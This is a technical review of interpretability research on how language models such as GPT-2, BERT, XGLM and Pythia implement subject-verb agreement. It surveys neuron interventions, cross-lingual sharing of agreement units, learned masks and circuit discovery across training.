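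The match is weaker evidence than it appears. Choosing the best layer for each model makes some match likely, and there is no baseline showing how well a cruder matrix would do. Finlayson and colleagues also doubled the weight of the distance between subject and verb, because their first matrix made "within a relative clause" look too similar to the structures with intervening nouns. Whether and how far subject and verb are separated therefore accounts for 3 of the 8 points by which structures can differ. If the neuron measurements differ between adjacent and separated subjects for some other reason, that difference alone will produce part of the match.

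If agreement relied on two entirely separate mechanisms, we would not expect the overlaps found in Transformer-XL. The simple structure shared more neurons with sentences that contain an attractor than "within a relative clause" did, even though the verb in the simple structure directly follows its subject.

### The word position of the changed neurons

Finlayson and colleagues do not say at which word they changed the neurons. They follow the approach of Vig and colleagues, who always changed neurons at the swapped word, which in an agreement experiment is the subject.

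The results also suggest that the interventions changed neurons at the subject, not at the last word of the prompt, such as "cars" in "the mother behind the cars". GPT-2 computes the verb's probabilities from the final layer's output at the last word, so replacing all the coordinates of that output would produce the entire total effect. The effects of the individual coordinates could not then all be zero, yet in the uppermost layers they were. The effects also peaked at layer 0. Only the subject's embedding differs between the "mother" and "mothers" versions, so replacing the coordinates of "cars" at that layer would change nothing.

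If they changed the neurons at the subject, a single mechanism could produce both patterns. Imagine a model with four layers that always does the same thing. It records the subject's number at the subject, copies it to later words by attention in layer 3, and uses it at the last word to choose the verb. Now give a neuron at the subject its plural value after each layer in turn:

| Neuron changed after | "the boy near the cars" | "the boy" |
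|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | Attention in layer 3 copies the changed value | The change is already at the last word |
| Layer 3 | Attention has already copied the original value | The change is already at the last word |
| Layer 4 | No attention layer is left, so the effect is exactly zero | The change directly alters the scores of the verb forms |

In the longer sentence, the effect has to disappear by the final layer. In the shorter one, the model predicts the verb at the subject, which is the last word, so the effect can persist through the final layer. It may even grow, since late coordinates feed almost directly into the verb's score, while an early change has to carry through the layers in between. Adding one adverb after the subject is enough to switch the pattern, because the model then predicts the verb at the adverb.

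Later work on other left-to-right models supports this account. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) studies agreement across a relative clause in Gemma 2B, which has 18 layers. Replacing the activations at the subject in early layers changed the verb. Attention at layer 13 then carried the subject's number to the last word, where MLP blocks in later layers acted on it. The late layers therefore matter for agreement in such sentences, but an experiment that changes activations only at the subject can't detect their contribution.

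Word position explains why the effects in the second pattern must end at zero, but not where they peak. Their rise in the upper-middle layers suggests that at that depth the subject's number is concentrated in fewer coordinates, or in those that attention is about to read. The rise helps show where GPT-2 handles number, though explaining it doesn't require a second mechanism.

Finlayson and colleagues found no consistent effects of individual attention heads when they swapped the subject's number in GPT-2 Small, and the effects over all heads added up to roughly zero. If they used attention weights as the mediator, as Vig and colleagues did, this is not surprising even if attention carries the number. A head can give "boys" the same weight as "boy" and still pass on a different number, because the information it takes from the word has changed.

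Setting heads to zero gave more consistent results. One head in the lowest layer always had a strong effect, and it always attended to the second word of the prompt. That word is the subject in every structure except "within a relative clause", so the head may be useful for agreement without responding to syntax.

### XLNet and masked models

XLNet can be used to test the positional explanation because it predicts each word from a separate vector that contains the word's position but not the word itself. XLNet therefore never predicts the verb from the subject's vector, even when the two words are adjacent. If the two patterns in GPT-2 come from this difference in position, XLNet should have only the pattern that ends at zero, and it does.

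Finlayson and colleagues attribute the single pattern to XLNet's training on many word orders, which they argue keeps it from developing separate mechanisms for short and long distances. Their results also fit this explanation, but the neuron overlaps fit it less well. If XLNet had one mechanism for all structures, its important neurons should overlap strongly and about equally across them. Instead, the overlap was lower than in the other models and higher between similar structures. The positional explanation doesn't predict such overlap, because it concerns only where a change can reach the verb.

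Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, found two patterns in masked models as well, which are harder to explain by position. A model like BERT predicts a missing verb from the verb's own position, which is always separate from the subject's, so position alone would again suggest a single pattern. Something about separating the subject from its verb must therefore change the measurements even when the model never predicts the verb from the subject's position.

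The subject's number may take a different route to the verb in short sentences than in long ones. If the verb directly follows the subject, no words in between can pass the number along. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT uses these words in longer sentences, and that blocking every word's attention to the subject did the most damage across layers 2 to 8. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) reports that in BERT the number starts at the subject, spreads to other words in the middle layers and ends at the verb. It spread most when the sentence contained further cues to number, such as an embedded verb that agrees with the subject. Differences in this intermediate stage could give short and long sentences different curves, even if the model records the number and chooses the verb in the same way in both.

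Whether this counts as one mechanism or two depends partly on how "mechanism" is defined. When a phrase separates the subject from the verb, the model has to move the subject's number to another word, which it doesn't have to do with "the athlete" alone. The stronger claim is that the model also uses different neurons to record the number or to choose the verb form. The layer patterns can't establish this, and Mueller and colleagues accept that their data fit either one mechanism or two.

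A more direct test is to locate a mechanism in one kind of sentence and check whether it also works in the other. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, located agreement in Pythia-1B using only sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "the key to the cabinet". They found that 18 hidden MLP neurons and one attention head capture the main channel for the subject's number. They report that these components also work for other forms of agreement, including sentences with no distractor between subject and verb. That set has only 32 pairs, and Finlayson and colleagues changed coordinates other than hidden MLP neurons, but the result favours a largely shared mechanism.

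In a much smaller model, one route can be enough. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer that always predicts the verb from a special symbol at the end of the prompt, so the subject and the prediction never share a position. The model chose the right verb form in over 99% of sentences, whether they had no attractor or as many as three. In three of four training runs, blocking a single attention link from the subject to the final symbol reduced accuracy to chance, about 50%. In the fourth, some of the information took another route through the first layer, so training the same model on the same simple task doesn't always produce the same route.

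## Agreement neurons across five languages

A model trained on several languages could use the same neurons for verb agreement in every language or learn separate ones for each. In 2022, Mueller and colleagues used the method of Finlayson and colleagues to test which it does. As before, a neuron is one coordinate of a layer's output.

The existing evidence for shared neurons came from probes. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022), in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, applied a neuron-level probe to 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories and found significant overlap between languages. But a probe can pick out neurons that the model never uses. In behavioural tests, the languages did not seem to help one another. *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models* (2020) reports that a multilingual LSTM was less accurate at agreement than monolingual LSTMs, which gives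 little sign of sharing.

### Models and sentences

Mueller and colleagues chose Finnish and four Indo-European languages: English, French, German and Dutch. They reasoned that if such similar languages don't share agreement neurons, more distant ones are unlikely to.

| Model | Languages | Prediction | Layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and its French, German, Dutch and Finnish counterparts | one each | masked word | 12 | 9,984 |
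| Multilingual BERT (mBERT) | many | masked word | 12 | 9,984 |
| GPT-2 (345 million parameters) | English | next word | 24 | 25,600 |
| XGLM (564 million parameters) | many | next word | 24 | 25,600 |

The neuron counts equal 13 × 768 and 25 × 1,024, so they include the word embeddings.

The sentences are translations of three structures from the 2021 experiments: simple agreement, agreement across a prepositional phrase and agreement across a relative clause. Each structure has up to 200 sentences.

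Every subject and verb form had to be a single token, the unit of text that a model processes. Models split rarer words into several tokens, and there is no principled way to compare the probabilities of verb forms with different numbers of tokens in a masked model. This requirement restricted the experiment to common words in languages with plenty of training text and excluded XLM-R, a more recent multilingual masked model that splits too many of the nouns and verbs. Since few of the original sentences met the requirement, Mueller and colleagues also wrote a set with shorter, more common words, such as "cats" and "see". The results may not apply to words that a model splits. If "observes" consists of "observe" and "s", a different mechanism might determine the ending.

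### The collocation and plausibility baselines

A neuron could affect the verb simply because it passes on any kind of information about the preceding word. To test for this, Mueller and colleagues designed two English tasks that involve no agreement.

The first uses pairs of words that often occur together, such as "coaxial cable" and "police officer". Swapping the first word changes the ratio of the two possible second words:

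before: p(officer | coaxial) / p(cable | coaxial)

after: p(officer | police) / p(cable | police)

A neuron's indirect effect is the relative change in this ratio when the model reads "coaxial" but the neuron is set to its value for "police". The second task uses nouns and their typical adjectives, either next to each other ("red apple") or apart ("the apple is red").

Mueller and colleagues then selected the 30 neurons with the largest indirect effects for each task and each agreement structure. In both mBERT and XGLM, the agreement neurons had little or no overlap with those from either baseline. This rules out that they simply pass information between neighbouring words in general, or that they have unusually large effects whatever the model is predicting.

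The comparison with the baselines doesn't show that the neurons are specific to syntax, because a neuron can have an indirect effect only if its value differs between the two inputs. "Athlete" and "athletes" differ in number, while "coaxial" and "police" differ in meaning, so the comparisons could easily select different neurons. A neuron that records whether a noun is singular or plural would rank high for agreement and low in both baselines, even if the model uses it for many other purposes. A stricter baseline would change a noun from singular to plural and measure the effect on something other than agreement.

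The sentences with short words also help test whether the neurons respond only to agreement. If they do, both English vocabularies should yield nearly the same neurons. The overlap between vocabularies was relatively high, especially in XGLM, but lower than the overlap between different structures with the same vocabulary. Mueller and colleagues accept that features of particular words may account for a notable part of the overlap.

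### How much the languages share

Two random selections of 30 neurons from 9,984 have an expected overlap of 30 × 30 / 9,984, or about 0.09 neurons. The probability that they have at least one in common is

1 − C(9954, 30) / C(9984, 30) ≈ 0.086

where C(n, 30) is the number of ways to choose 30 neurons from n. Within English, different agreement structures shared far more neurons than this, in both mBERT and XGLM. When Mueller and colleagues repeated the comparison with a randomly initialised mBERT, the overlap was close to zero.

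Agreement neurons overlapped much less between languages. In XGLM, the overlap was still significant for every pair of structures, but most agreement neurons were specific to one language. The same structure in two languages shared no more neurons than different structures did, so the shared neurons may handle agreement in general. In mBERT, the overlap was significant only when one structure contained a prepositional phrase and the other also had words between the subject and verb. These comparisons paired English with French, German and Dutch, and did not include Finnish.

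Part of the contrast between the two models may come from their size. The probability of sharing at least one neuron by chance is 0.086 in mBERT but only about 0.035 in XGLM, because XGLM has more neurons. A single shared neuron would thus be significant at the 5% level in XGLM but not in mBERT. The random baseline is also too lenient for both models, since residual connections can cause one shared coordinate to be counted in several layers.

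Low overlap between languages also has to be compared with the overlap between samples from the same language. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports extracting circuits, or sets of connections between components, for English agreement. Circuits from random samples of the same kind of sentence differed about as much as circuits from sentences with rarer or more common words, yet the circuits kept about 90% of the full model's accuracy on average. Translation changes every word, so the fairest comparison for English and French would be the overlap between the two English vocabularies. Vocabulary probably explains some, but not all, of the drop between languages.

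English and French had the most prominent overlap in agreement neurons, even though English is more closely related to German and Dutch. Mueller and colleagues point to the two languages' large shared vocabulary and similar word order. The shared vocabulary makes it harder to tell whether the overlap reflects grammar.

de Varda and Marelli (2023), in *Data-driven Cross-lingual Syntax*, found more sharing in masked models. In both mBERT and XLM-R, the neurons that encode agreement overlapped significantly across languages, with more overlap in XLM-R and for long-distance agreement. A small set of neurons could detect agreement errors across languages, but its contribution to agreement was "not decisive". The greater overlap at long distance matches the one exception that Mueller and colleagues found in mBERT.

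### Intervening on growing sets of neurons

Mueller and colleagues replaced growing sets of neurons to see how many take part in agreement, as Vig and colleagues had done for gender bias. They started with the neurons that had the largest individual effects and added them in groups of 96 in the BERT models and 128 in GPT-2 and XGLM. Replacing every neuron is equivalent to changing the subject itself, so the curve of effects must end at the total effect.

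They report the share of neurons at which the curve first reaches the total effect and the share at which it peaks. Some of the results for simple agreement are:

| Language and model | Reaches the total effect | Reaches its peak |
|---|---|---|
| English, mBERT | 1.0% (96 neurons) | 8.7% (864) |
| English, GPT-2 | 17.5% (4,480) | 25.0% (6,400) |
| English, XGLM | 4.5% (1,152) | 16.5% (4,224) |
| Dutch, XGLM | 0.5% (128) | 37.5% (9,600) |

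In English mBERT, the first group of 96 neurons (1.0%) was enough to match the total effect. This may not mean that the mechanism is very compact, because the total effect in masked models was often about a hundred times smaller than in left-to-right ones, and so much easier to match. The 1.0% is also the smallest value the procedure could produce.

The peak is easier to compare between models. It generally came earlier in masked models, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that these models encode agreement more sparsely. French mBERT is an exception, with a peak at 29.8%. The two measures differ widely for Dutch XGLM, where 128 neurons matched the total effect but the curve kept rising until 9,600. Many of those neurons may contribute very little, because any group that raises the effect even slightly moves the peak further along.

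Mueller and colleagues had expected multilingual models to use fewer neurons for agreement, because each language has fewer parameters available. But the share of neurons at which the intervention's effect peaked did not differ consistently between multilingual and monolingual models. Sentence structure mattered more. For simple agreement, the effect typically peaked at about 5–20% of neurons. In XGLM, when a relative clause with a singular noun intervened, almost every added group of neurons increased the effect.

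### A total effect near 0 and a peak near 340

For simple agreement, the total effect in mBERT was close to 0, but the effect of the best set of neurons peaked at about 340. This can happen if some neurons raise the probability of the right verb and others lower it. Suppose changing the subject from singular to plural multiplies the ratio of plural to singular verb probability by 341 through one group of neurons and divides it by 341 through the others. The two changes cancel, so the total effect is 0. Because the procedure adds the helpful neurons first, the effect climbs to 340 and then falls back to 0 as the others are added.

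Mueller and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests probably underestimate how sensitive masked models are to syntax. They suggest that the opposing neurons may specialise in something else, such as common word combinations, and interfere with agreement.

Changing the selected neurons strongly affects the choice of verb, which a probe could not have shown. The experiment doesn't show, however, that mBERT is better at agreement than its behaviour suggests. If the total effect for a sentence is exactly 0, the product of y(sg) and y(pl), the wrong-to-right probability ratios for the two versions, is 1. The right verb then can't be the more probable one in both versions. For instance, if y(sg) is 0.5 and y(pl) is 2, the singular verb is twice as probable as the plural after both subjects. A behavioural test that finds no preference for agreement in such sentences is correct.

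The peak of 340 also depends on selecting neurons by the direction of their effect, as in the experiment by Yan and colleagues, where a selected set shifted pronouns far more than changing the word itself did. Many tiny individual effects can also multiply into a large joint one, as in the gender experiments. The top agreement neurons recur across structures, so pure noise is an unlikely explanation for the peak in mBERT, but we can't infer from this how large a peak selection alone would produce. Choosing the neurons on half of the sentences and measuring their effect on the other half would help answer that.

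Opposing components are also common in models that handle agreement well. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* identifies an attention head in Gemma 2B that works against the correct verb, although the model as a whole prefers that verb. Counting only the helpful components in such a model would exaggerate its preference for the correct verb. One could test whether the opposing neurons in mBERT interfere with agreement by fixing them at their average values while the model processes new sentences. If Mueller and colleagues are right, agreement should improve and other predictions, such as those of common word combinations, should get worse.

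### Directions, heads and features in larger models

Later studies mostly compared languages using components other than single coordinates, and they generally found more sharing between languages. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) studied agreement in English and Spanish in Gemma 2B. In both languages, the same attention head in layer 13 carried the subject's number to the last word. They found that the direction along which the head's outputs for English sentences varied most separated singular from plural subjects.

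They then added this English direction to the head's output while the model read Spanish sentences with singular subjects, and the model switched to preferring plural verbs. When they subtracted the direction for sentences with plural subjects, the model switched to preferring singular verbs. The most probable words other than verbs stayed mostly the same. In Gemma 2 2B, a newer model, the intervention weakened the preference for the right verb in both cases but reversed it only after plural subjects.

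In Gemma 2B, hidden MLP neuron 2069 in layer 13 responds to the head's signal in both languages. When its value is positive, it promotes plural forms such as "are" and "were", and when its value is negative, it promotes singular forms such as "is" and "has". But neuron 1138 in layer 17 promotes plural verb forms in several languages other than English. The model thus seems to use a shared representation of the subject's number across languages, while some of the later neurons that use it to promote a verb form depend on the language.

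English and Spanish are fairly similar, so this result alone leaves the extent of sharing open. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, ran a broader test in four models with up to 3.4 billion parameters. They used 15 languages in all, though not every one for number agreement. Given an activation b and its counterpart s from a sentence with the other number, they replaced b with

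b + ((s − b) · a) a

where a is a direction of length 1. This gives the activation its counterfactual value along a and leaves everything else unchanged. They trained a on one language and tested it on the others. Directions for number agreement transferred significantly better than the controls, one of which paired the sentences with unrelated words as possible continuations. Transfer was weaker between languages with less similar syntax.

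*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* reports partial sharing of whole attention heads across 29 languages. It scored every head by its effect on the verb form and correlated the scores between languages. Among languages that mark agreement on the verb, the average correlation was 0.59. English resembled these languages more when the subject was in the third person singular, the one case where its present-tense verbs take an ending. Languages also looked more alike when the score was based on a comparison of two verb forms than when it was based on the correct form alone. The experiment used prompts for conjugating a verb, so the same heads may matter less in ordinary sentences.

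Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, used sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons because changing a single neuron often affects unrelated concepts too. These features are directions that an auxiliary network learns so that it can rebuild each activation from only a few of them. For 23 languages, Brinkmann and colleagues trained probes to detect concepts such as number, gender and tense in the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They then selected the 32 features with the largest estimated effect on each probe.

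Pairs of languages shared up to 50% of these features, measured as the number in both lists divided by the number in either. For two lists of 32, this means about 21 shared features. Removing all features that appeared in the lists of at least two languages lowered the average accuracy of the probes for Llama-3-8B to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%, so a small multilingual set accounted for most of the drop.

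These figures describe what the probes use, which may differ from what the model uses to choose a verb. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a strong effect on a probe had no similar effect on the generated text. They therefore also changed single features while the models translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the number, gender or tense of the translation without affecting the other concepts. But they typically had to set the features to values well outside the normal range, and the changes sometimes produced nonsense.

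### Why the choice of unit matters

The neuron experiments and this later work both indicate that languages share only part of their agreement machinery, but they differ on how much. The choice of unit can explain part of the gap, because two languages can use the same direction and still have different top neurons. Suppose that a plural subject shifts all 1,024 coordinates of a layer's output by similar amounts in both English and French. No coordinate stands out, so small differences between the sentences determine which 30 rank highest. The two lists may then have almost nothing in common, even though a direction learned from English would still work in French.

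Methods based on directions can also overstate how much mechanism languages share. Ferrando and Costa-jussà tuned the strength of their intervention on a separate set of examples. A strong enough push along the English direction might change Spanish verbs even if the model normally relies mostly on another direction for Spanish. Boguraev and colleagues' formula partly avoids this problem because it moves the activation only as far as the two sentences actually differ along that direction.

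XGLM and mBERT are also far smaller than most of the models in the later studies. Larger models might share more across languages, but the evidence for this is weak. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* reports no consistent relationship between model size and similarity across languages, and Boguraev and colleagues found no significant effect of size on average transfer.

A comparison of single coordinates in a larger model also suggests that the choice of unit matters. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) selected the coordinates of Gemma-3-4B that responded most strongly to agreement errors. Far fewer of these were shared between English and Russian or Chinese than between different kinds of agreement within English, although overlap increased with syntactic similarity across 57 languages.

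## Searching for sets of units with learned masks and circuit methods

Testing units one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination, such as two units that can stand in for each other. Ablating both would reveal them, but the experimenter would have to know which two to try. The LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues trained has 1,300 units, which can form about 118 billion different sets of four. Researchers therefore use an optimiser to search for the set.

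### A switch for every unit

De Cao and colleagues gave each unit of that LSTM a switch and a replacement value. Gradient descent chooses both. The switches together form what they call a binary mask. If h holds the outputs of the units, m the switches and b the replacement values, the network continues its computation from

ĥ = (1 − m) ∘ h + m ∘ b

A unit whose switch is 0 keeps its own output, and a unit whose switch is 1 gets the value from b. The search can set b to whatever works best, whereas a counterfactual value comes from another sentence.

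It minimises the ratio of the probability of the verb form that was originally more likely under the network to the probability of the other form. The intervention succeeds if this ratio drops below 1, which means that the other form is now more likely.

Turning on all 1,300 switches would make this easy, so a penalty grows for as long as the number of active switches exceeds a chosen limit. Another term penalises changes to the predictions at every word of the sentence, to discourage selecting units that also serve other functions. A switch that is either on or off has no gradient, so during training each one takes random values between 0 and 1, with a real chance of being exactly 0, and gradient descent adjusts the distribution of these values. After training, De Cao and colleagues set each switch to 1 if its expected value is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise.

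The search used 11,000 sentences from the templates of Lakretz and colleagues for training and 1,000 more for testing. Changing an average of 5 units at the subject alone flipped 88.8% of verbs, while changing an average of 3.3 units at every word before the verb flipped 99.3%. The subject-only search gave nearly the same result on five networks with different starting weights (88.7% with 4.7 units).

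The next table shows how often searches on the original network selected each unit, over 10 runs for the subject-only version and 25 for the other version.

| Unit | Layer | Changed at the subject | Changed at every word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 93 | 1 | 100% | – |
| 224 | 1 | – | 32% |
| 357 | 1 | 30% | – |
| 498 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 571 | 1 | 60% | – |
| 630 | 1 | 100% | 56% |
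| 776 | 2 | – | 100% |
| 988 | 2 | – | 44% |

The selected units only partly match the two number units from 2019. The every-word search always selected the plural unit, 776, but selected the singular unit, 988, in fewer than half of its runs. The shares of runs that selected 988 and 630 add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the search needed one of the two but not both.

The values the search chose for units 776 and 988 fit the earlier account well. In the 2019 recordings, a negative value of 776 favours a plural verb and a negative value of 988 favours a singular one. The search set 776 to −1 and 988 to 0.19 for one direction of change, and 776 to 0.52 and 988 to −1 for the other. In each case, it activated the unit for the wrong number and silenced or reversed the other unit.

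Neither unit appears in the subject-only list. This may be because the intervention replaces an LSTM unit's output, h, but not the content of its cell, c, so a number that 776 has already stored survives the change. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the units on this list initialise a memory that other units then maintain. All the listed units are in the first layer, which feeds the second.

Units 79 and 498 turned up in every run of both searches, although neither had stood out when ablated alone in 2019. They may work only as part of a set, but the difference could also come from the replacement value, since De Cao and colleagues did not use zero as the 2019 ablations had. In the subject-only search, the replacement value for unit 79 is −0.93 or 0.96, depending on the direction. If its output is normally close to zero, zero ablation would barely have changed it, and setting it alone to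 one of these values might have a large effect.

De Cao and colleagues also conclude that the units play no other discernible role, partly because the penalty on other predictions hardly changed which solutions the search found. But the test sentences use the small vocabulary of the 2019 templates, so they would not reveal many other roles. Their parallel search for gender bias, which flipped 95.8% of pronouns, supports the conclusion better because it selected none of the units in the table.

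### Circuit probing

A search that optimises for flipped verbs selects any units that flip them, regardless of what those units compute. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) instead start from a hypothesis about an intermediate variable, such as the number of the subject, and look for the part of a model that computes it. They then test whether that part affects the verb.

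They search one attention or MLP block at a time. A neuron here is a column in one of the block's weight matrices. They keep the weights fixed and train a mask that selects which neurons to keep, so that the block's output at the last word before the verb forms two clusters, one for singular subjects and one for plural. A penalty limits how many neurons the mask keeps. To check the result, they take one example output from each cluster and classify new sentences by which example their outputs are closer to. They then remove the selected neurons from the full model and measure subject-verb agreement. For comparison, they remove five random sets of equal size, drawn from the neurons the mask left out.

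In GPT-2 Small, removing the set from the attention block of layer 6 substantially reduced agreement, while removing random sets did not. Removing it also reduced agreement in sentences with two distractors, such as "the books by the architects next to the executives", although the search had used sentences with only one. The model still predicted sensible next words, but fewer of them matched the subject's number. A separate search for the number of the noun at the last word found a set in the MLP block of layer 0, and removing that set reduced agreement almost to chance.

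Masks in most attention layers could sort sentences by the subject's number, but no other block showed such a clear drop when Lepori and colleagues removed the set of units. Relying on the clusters alone, without this separate test, would have placed agreement in far too many layers.

In GPT-2 Medium, they found no set whose removal did much harm to agreement, and they suggest that several blocks may compute the subject's number redundantly. The method searches within a single block, so it can miss redundancy between blocks, just as single-unit ablation can miss redundancy between units. If two blocks can each supply the number, removing a set from only one of them will do little harm.

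### Agreement during training

Yao and colleagues studied how such a set develops in Pythia, a family of open transformers with published checkpoints from throughout training. They used Pythia-1B and ten runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. Their units were hidden MLP neurons, of which Pythia-1B has 131,072. They used 400 minimal pairs to find components and 192 to test them. Each sentence has a prepositional phrase between the subject and verb, as in "The guard near the doctors".

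They don't learn a mask. They first score every neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the model's preference for the right verb, computed in a linearised copy of the model. Then they intervene on the top-ranked neurons together. The preference, G, is the average logarithm of the right form's probability divided by the wrong form's, which keeps a few extreme sentences from dominating the result. Two measures describe what a set of components does:

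necessity = (G − G with the set at its average) / G

sufficiency = (G − G with the set at its counterfactual values) / (G − G after changing the subject itself)

For example, G is 3.48 in the fully trained Pythia-1B, so the right form is about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Changing the subject's number changes G to −3.48. If mean ablation of a set lowers G to 0.76, the set's necessity is 78%. If counterfactual replacement lowers G to −2.29, its sufficiency is 83%.

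The models learned agreement within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps. Until step 512, they preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. The median Pythia-410M run got 96.9% of pairs right by step 2,000 and 91.7% at the end of training. A pair counts as right only if the model is right for both the singular and the plural subject. A model that always predicts "is", or always follows the preceding noun, gives the same answer to both and scores zero. This test therefore can't distinguish the two early phases that Michaelov and Arnett observed in models from the same family.

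The scores changed little after step 2,000, but the neurons responsible for them changed a great deal. The table shows the number of top-ranked neurons at the subject that Yao and colleagues needed for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50%. Seeds 3 and 4 of Pythia-410M had training problems, so the table lists them separately.

| Training step | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
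|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| Pythia-410M, median of eight runs | 473 | 154 | 51 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 3 | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

Most neurons in the small late sets were already in the larger early ones. All 21 neurons that Pythia-1B needed at step 18,000 were among the 42 it needed at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set. The sets don't always keep shrinking, since two of the eight ordinary runs needed more neurons at the end than at step 50,000. The set sizes are estimates, because Yao and colleagues tested only powers of two and interpolated between them.

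Training loss spiked late for seeds 3 and 4. At the same point, the number of neurons they needed jumped, and the new sets included none of seed 3's earlier 12 neurons and only one of seed 4's earlier 35. Seed 3's agreement did not get worse, so the same model can produce the same behaviour with entirely different top neurons at different times.

The most important attention heads changed during training too. At step 2,000, two heads in layer 15 of Pythia-1B carried most of the number information to the last word. By step 18,000, head 7 in layer 13 had become the most important, and many of the neurons that had affected the output through layer 15 now did so through this head. The most important head also changed in six of the ten Pythia-410M runs.

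Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, had tracked agreement and three other tasks over training in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They defined a circuit as the smallest part of the model that achieves at least 80% of the full model's performance when everything outside it receives activations from a contrasting input. They too found heads that swap roles while performance stays stable, but circuit size fluctuated over training with no clear pattern. The results are compatible because Tigges and colleagues treated each MLP block as a single component, so a block counts once whether agreement depends on 500 of its neurons or on 5.

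It is still unclear why the set shrinks. Yao and colleagues suggest that during training the model first forms a makeshift solution from features that happen to be useful, which then helps it learn a more specialised one.

### The final circuit in Pythia-1B

For the last checkpoint of Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues built a small circuit partly by hand. They combined highly ranked neurons with a few that they had found by another method, then dropped three of the 21 candidates because removing them made little difference. This left 18 neurons and the head in layer 13:

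- **At the subject**, ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 respond to plural nouns. One of them averages 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on words that aren't nouns.
- **At the last word**, three neurons in layer 14 promote the right verb form, and five in layers 14 and 15 work against it. Ablating those five raised G by about 25%.

The neurons at the subject are consistent with Solinsky and Pakhomov's finding that a smaller Pythia model marks plural nouns but not singular ones. At the last word, however, some neurons are active only after singular subjects.

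The circuit's necessity is 78% and its sufficiency 83%, as in the worked example. Using all the hidden neurons in the same layers and positions, roughly 6,000 times as many, raises these figures only to 83% and 88%. But the head alone reaches 67% and 68%. Setting the head's output directly overrides anything the ten subject neurons would have sent through it, so the joint score is weak evidence about those ten. The training table gives better evidence for neurons at the subject, since the top 31 reached 50% without the head.

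The circuit carries over well to several new kinds of sentence:

| Test | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| No second noun | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia sentences | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

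Sufficiency also stayed above 80% with 13 new subjects and with 36 new verbs. But the relative clauses are a fairly mild test, because their nouns are always singular and their verbs are in the past tense, so a verb like "liked" gives no competing cue to number. Phrases like "the farmer that the parents love", which Finlayson and colleagues used, would be harder.

When the sentence included an adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency dropped to 42%, and the intervention no longer flipped the verb on average. Yao and colleagues suspect that the neurons at the last word work only when that word ends a noun phrase. Activations from the simplest sentences, such as "The guards", moved the verb in longer sentences only 53–59% of the way, whereas activations from relative clauses moved it 95–97% of the way in sentences with a prepositional phrase. The model's way of carrying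 number forward thus seems to be shared across structures more than its final choice of verb form. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports a similar division in Pythia-70M, where the circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases overlap strongly with each other but less with the one for simple agreement.

### A much larger circuit in GPT-2

Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, found a circuit of a very different size. He ranked the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small by their individual effects and added them to the circuit one by one as long as accuracy improved. He replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with outputs from other, randomly chosen prompts.

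For prompts like "Alice", where the model should prefer "walks" to "walk", a circuit of 12 heads reached 65% accuracy, compared with 70% for the full model. With plural subjects such as "Alice and Bob", a circuit of 23 heads reached 53%, compared with 88%. When the prompts also varied in tense, negation and other respects, the circuit grew to 125 heads and reached 80%, compared with 100% for the full model.

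The contrast with Pythia-1B arises partly because the two studies test different things. Yao and colleagues change a few components and leave the rest of the model working, so their circuit only has to control the verb's number. Africa's circuit has to work without the other heads, including any that detect that a verb is due or which tense it needs. He also left MLP neurons out of the search, although they play a large part in Pythia-1B.

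The low scores reflect the limits of the search more than those of GPT-2. The first 12 heads come from prompts that all have singular subjects, so heads that simply favour "walks" would pass but would not help with "Alice and Bob". Africa warns against drawing conclusions from the poor results, because adding heads one at a time misses those that help only in combination.

### Solutions that the model may not use

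Optimising over whole sets avoids that problem. As Yan and colleagues found with gender bias, a jointly chosen set can have a far larger effect than one assembled from individual rankings. However, the optimiser may find a solution that the network does not itself use. De Cao and colleagues' search set unit 776 to −1.00, a value that an LSTM unit's output can approach but never reach. Their result shows that a handful of units is enough to control the verb, but not that the network normally controls it through those units. Ablation and influence paths provide independent evidence of that only for units 776 and 988.

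The solution a search finds may also not be the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several circuits can reproduce a network's behaviour without error. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the discovered circuit, and other work in which explanations looked faithful on the data used to find them but failed on new data.

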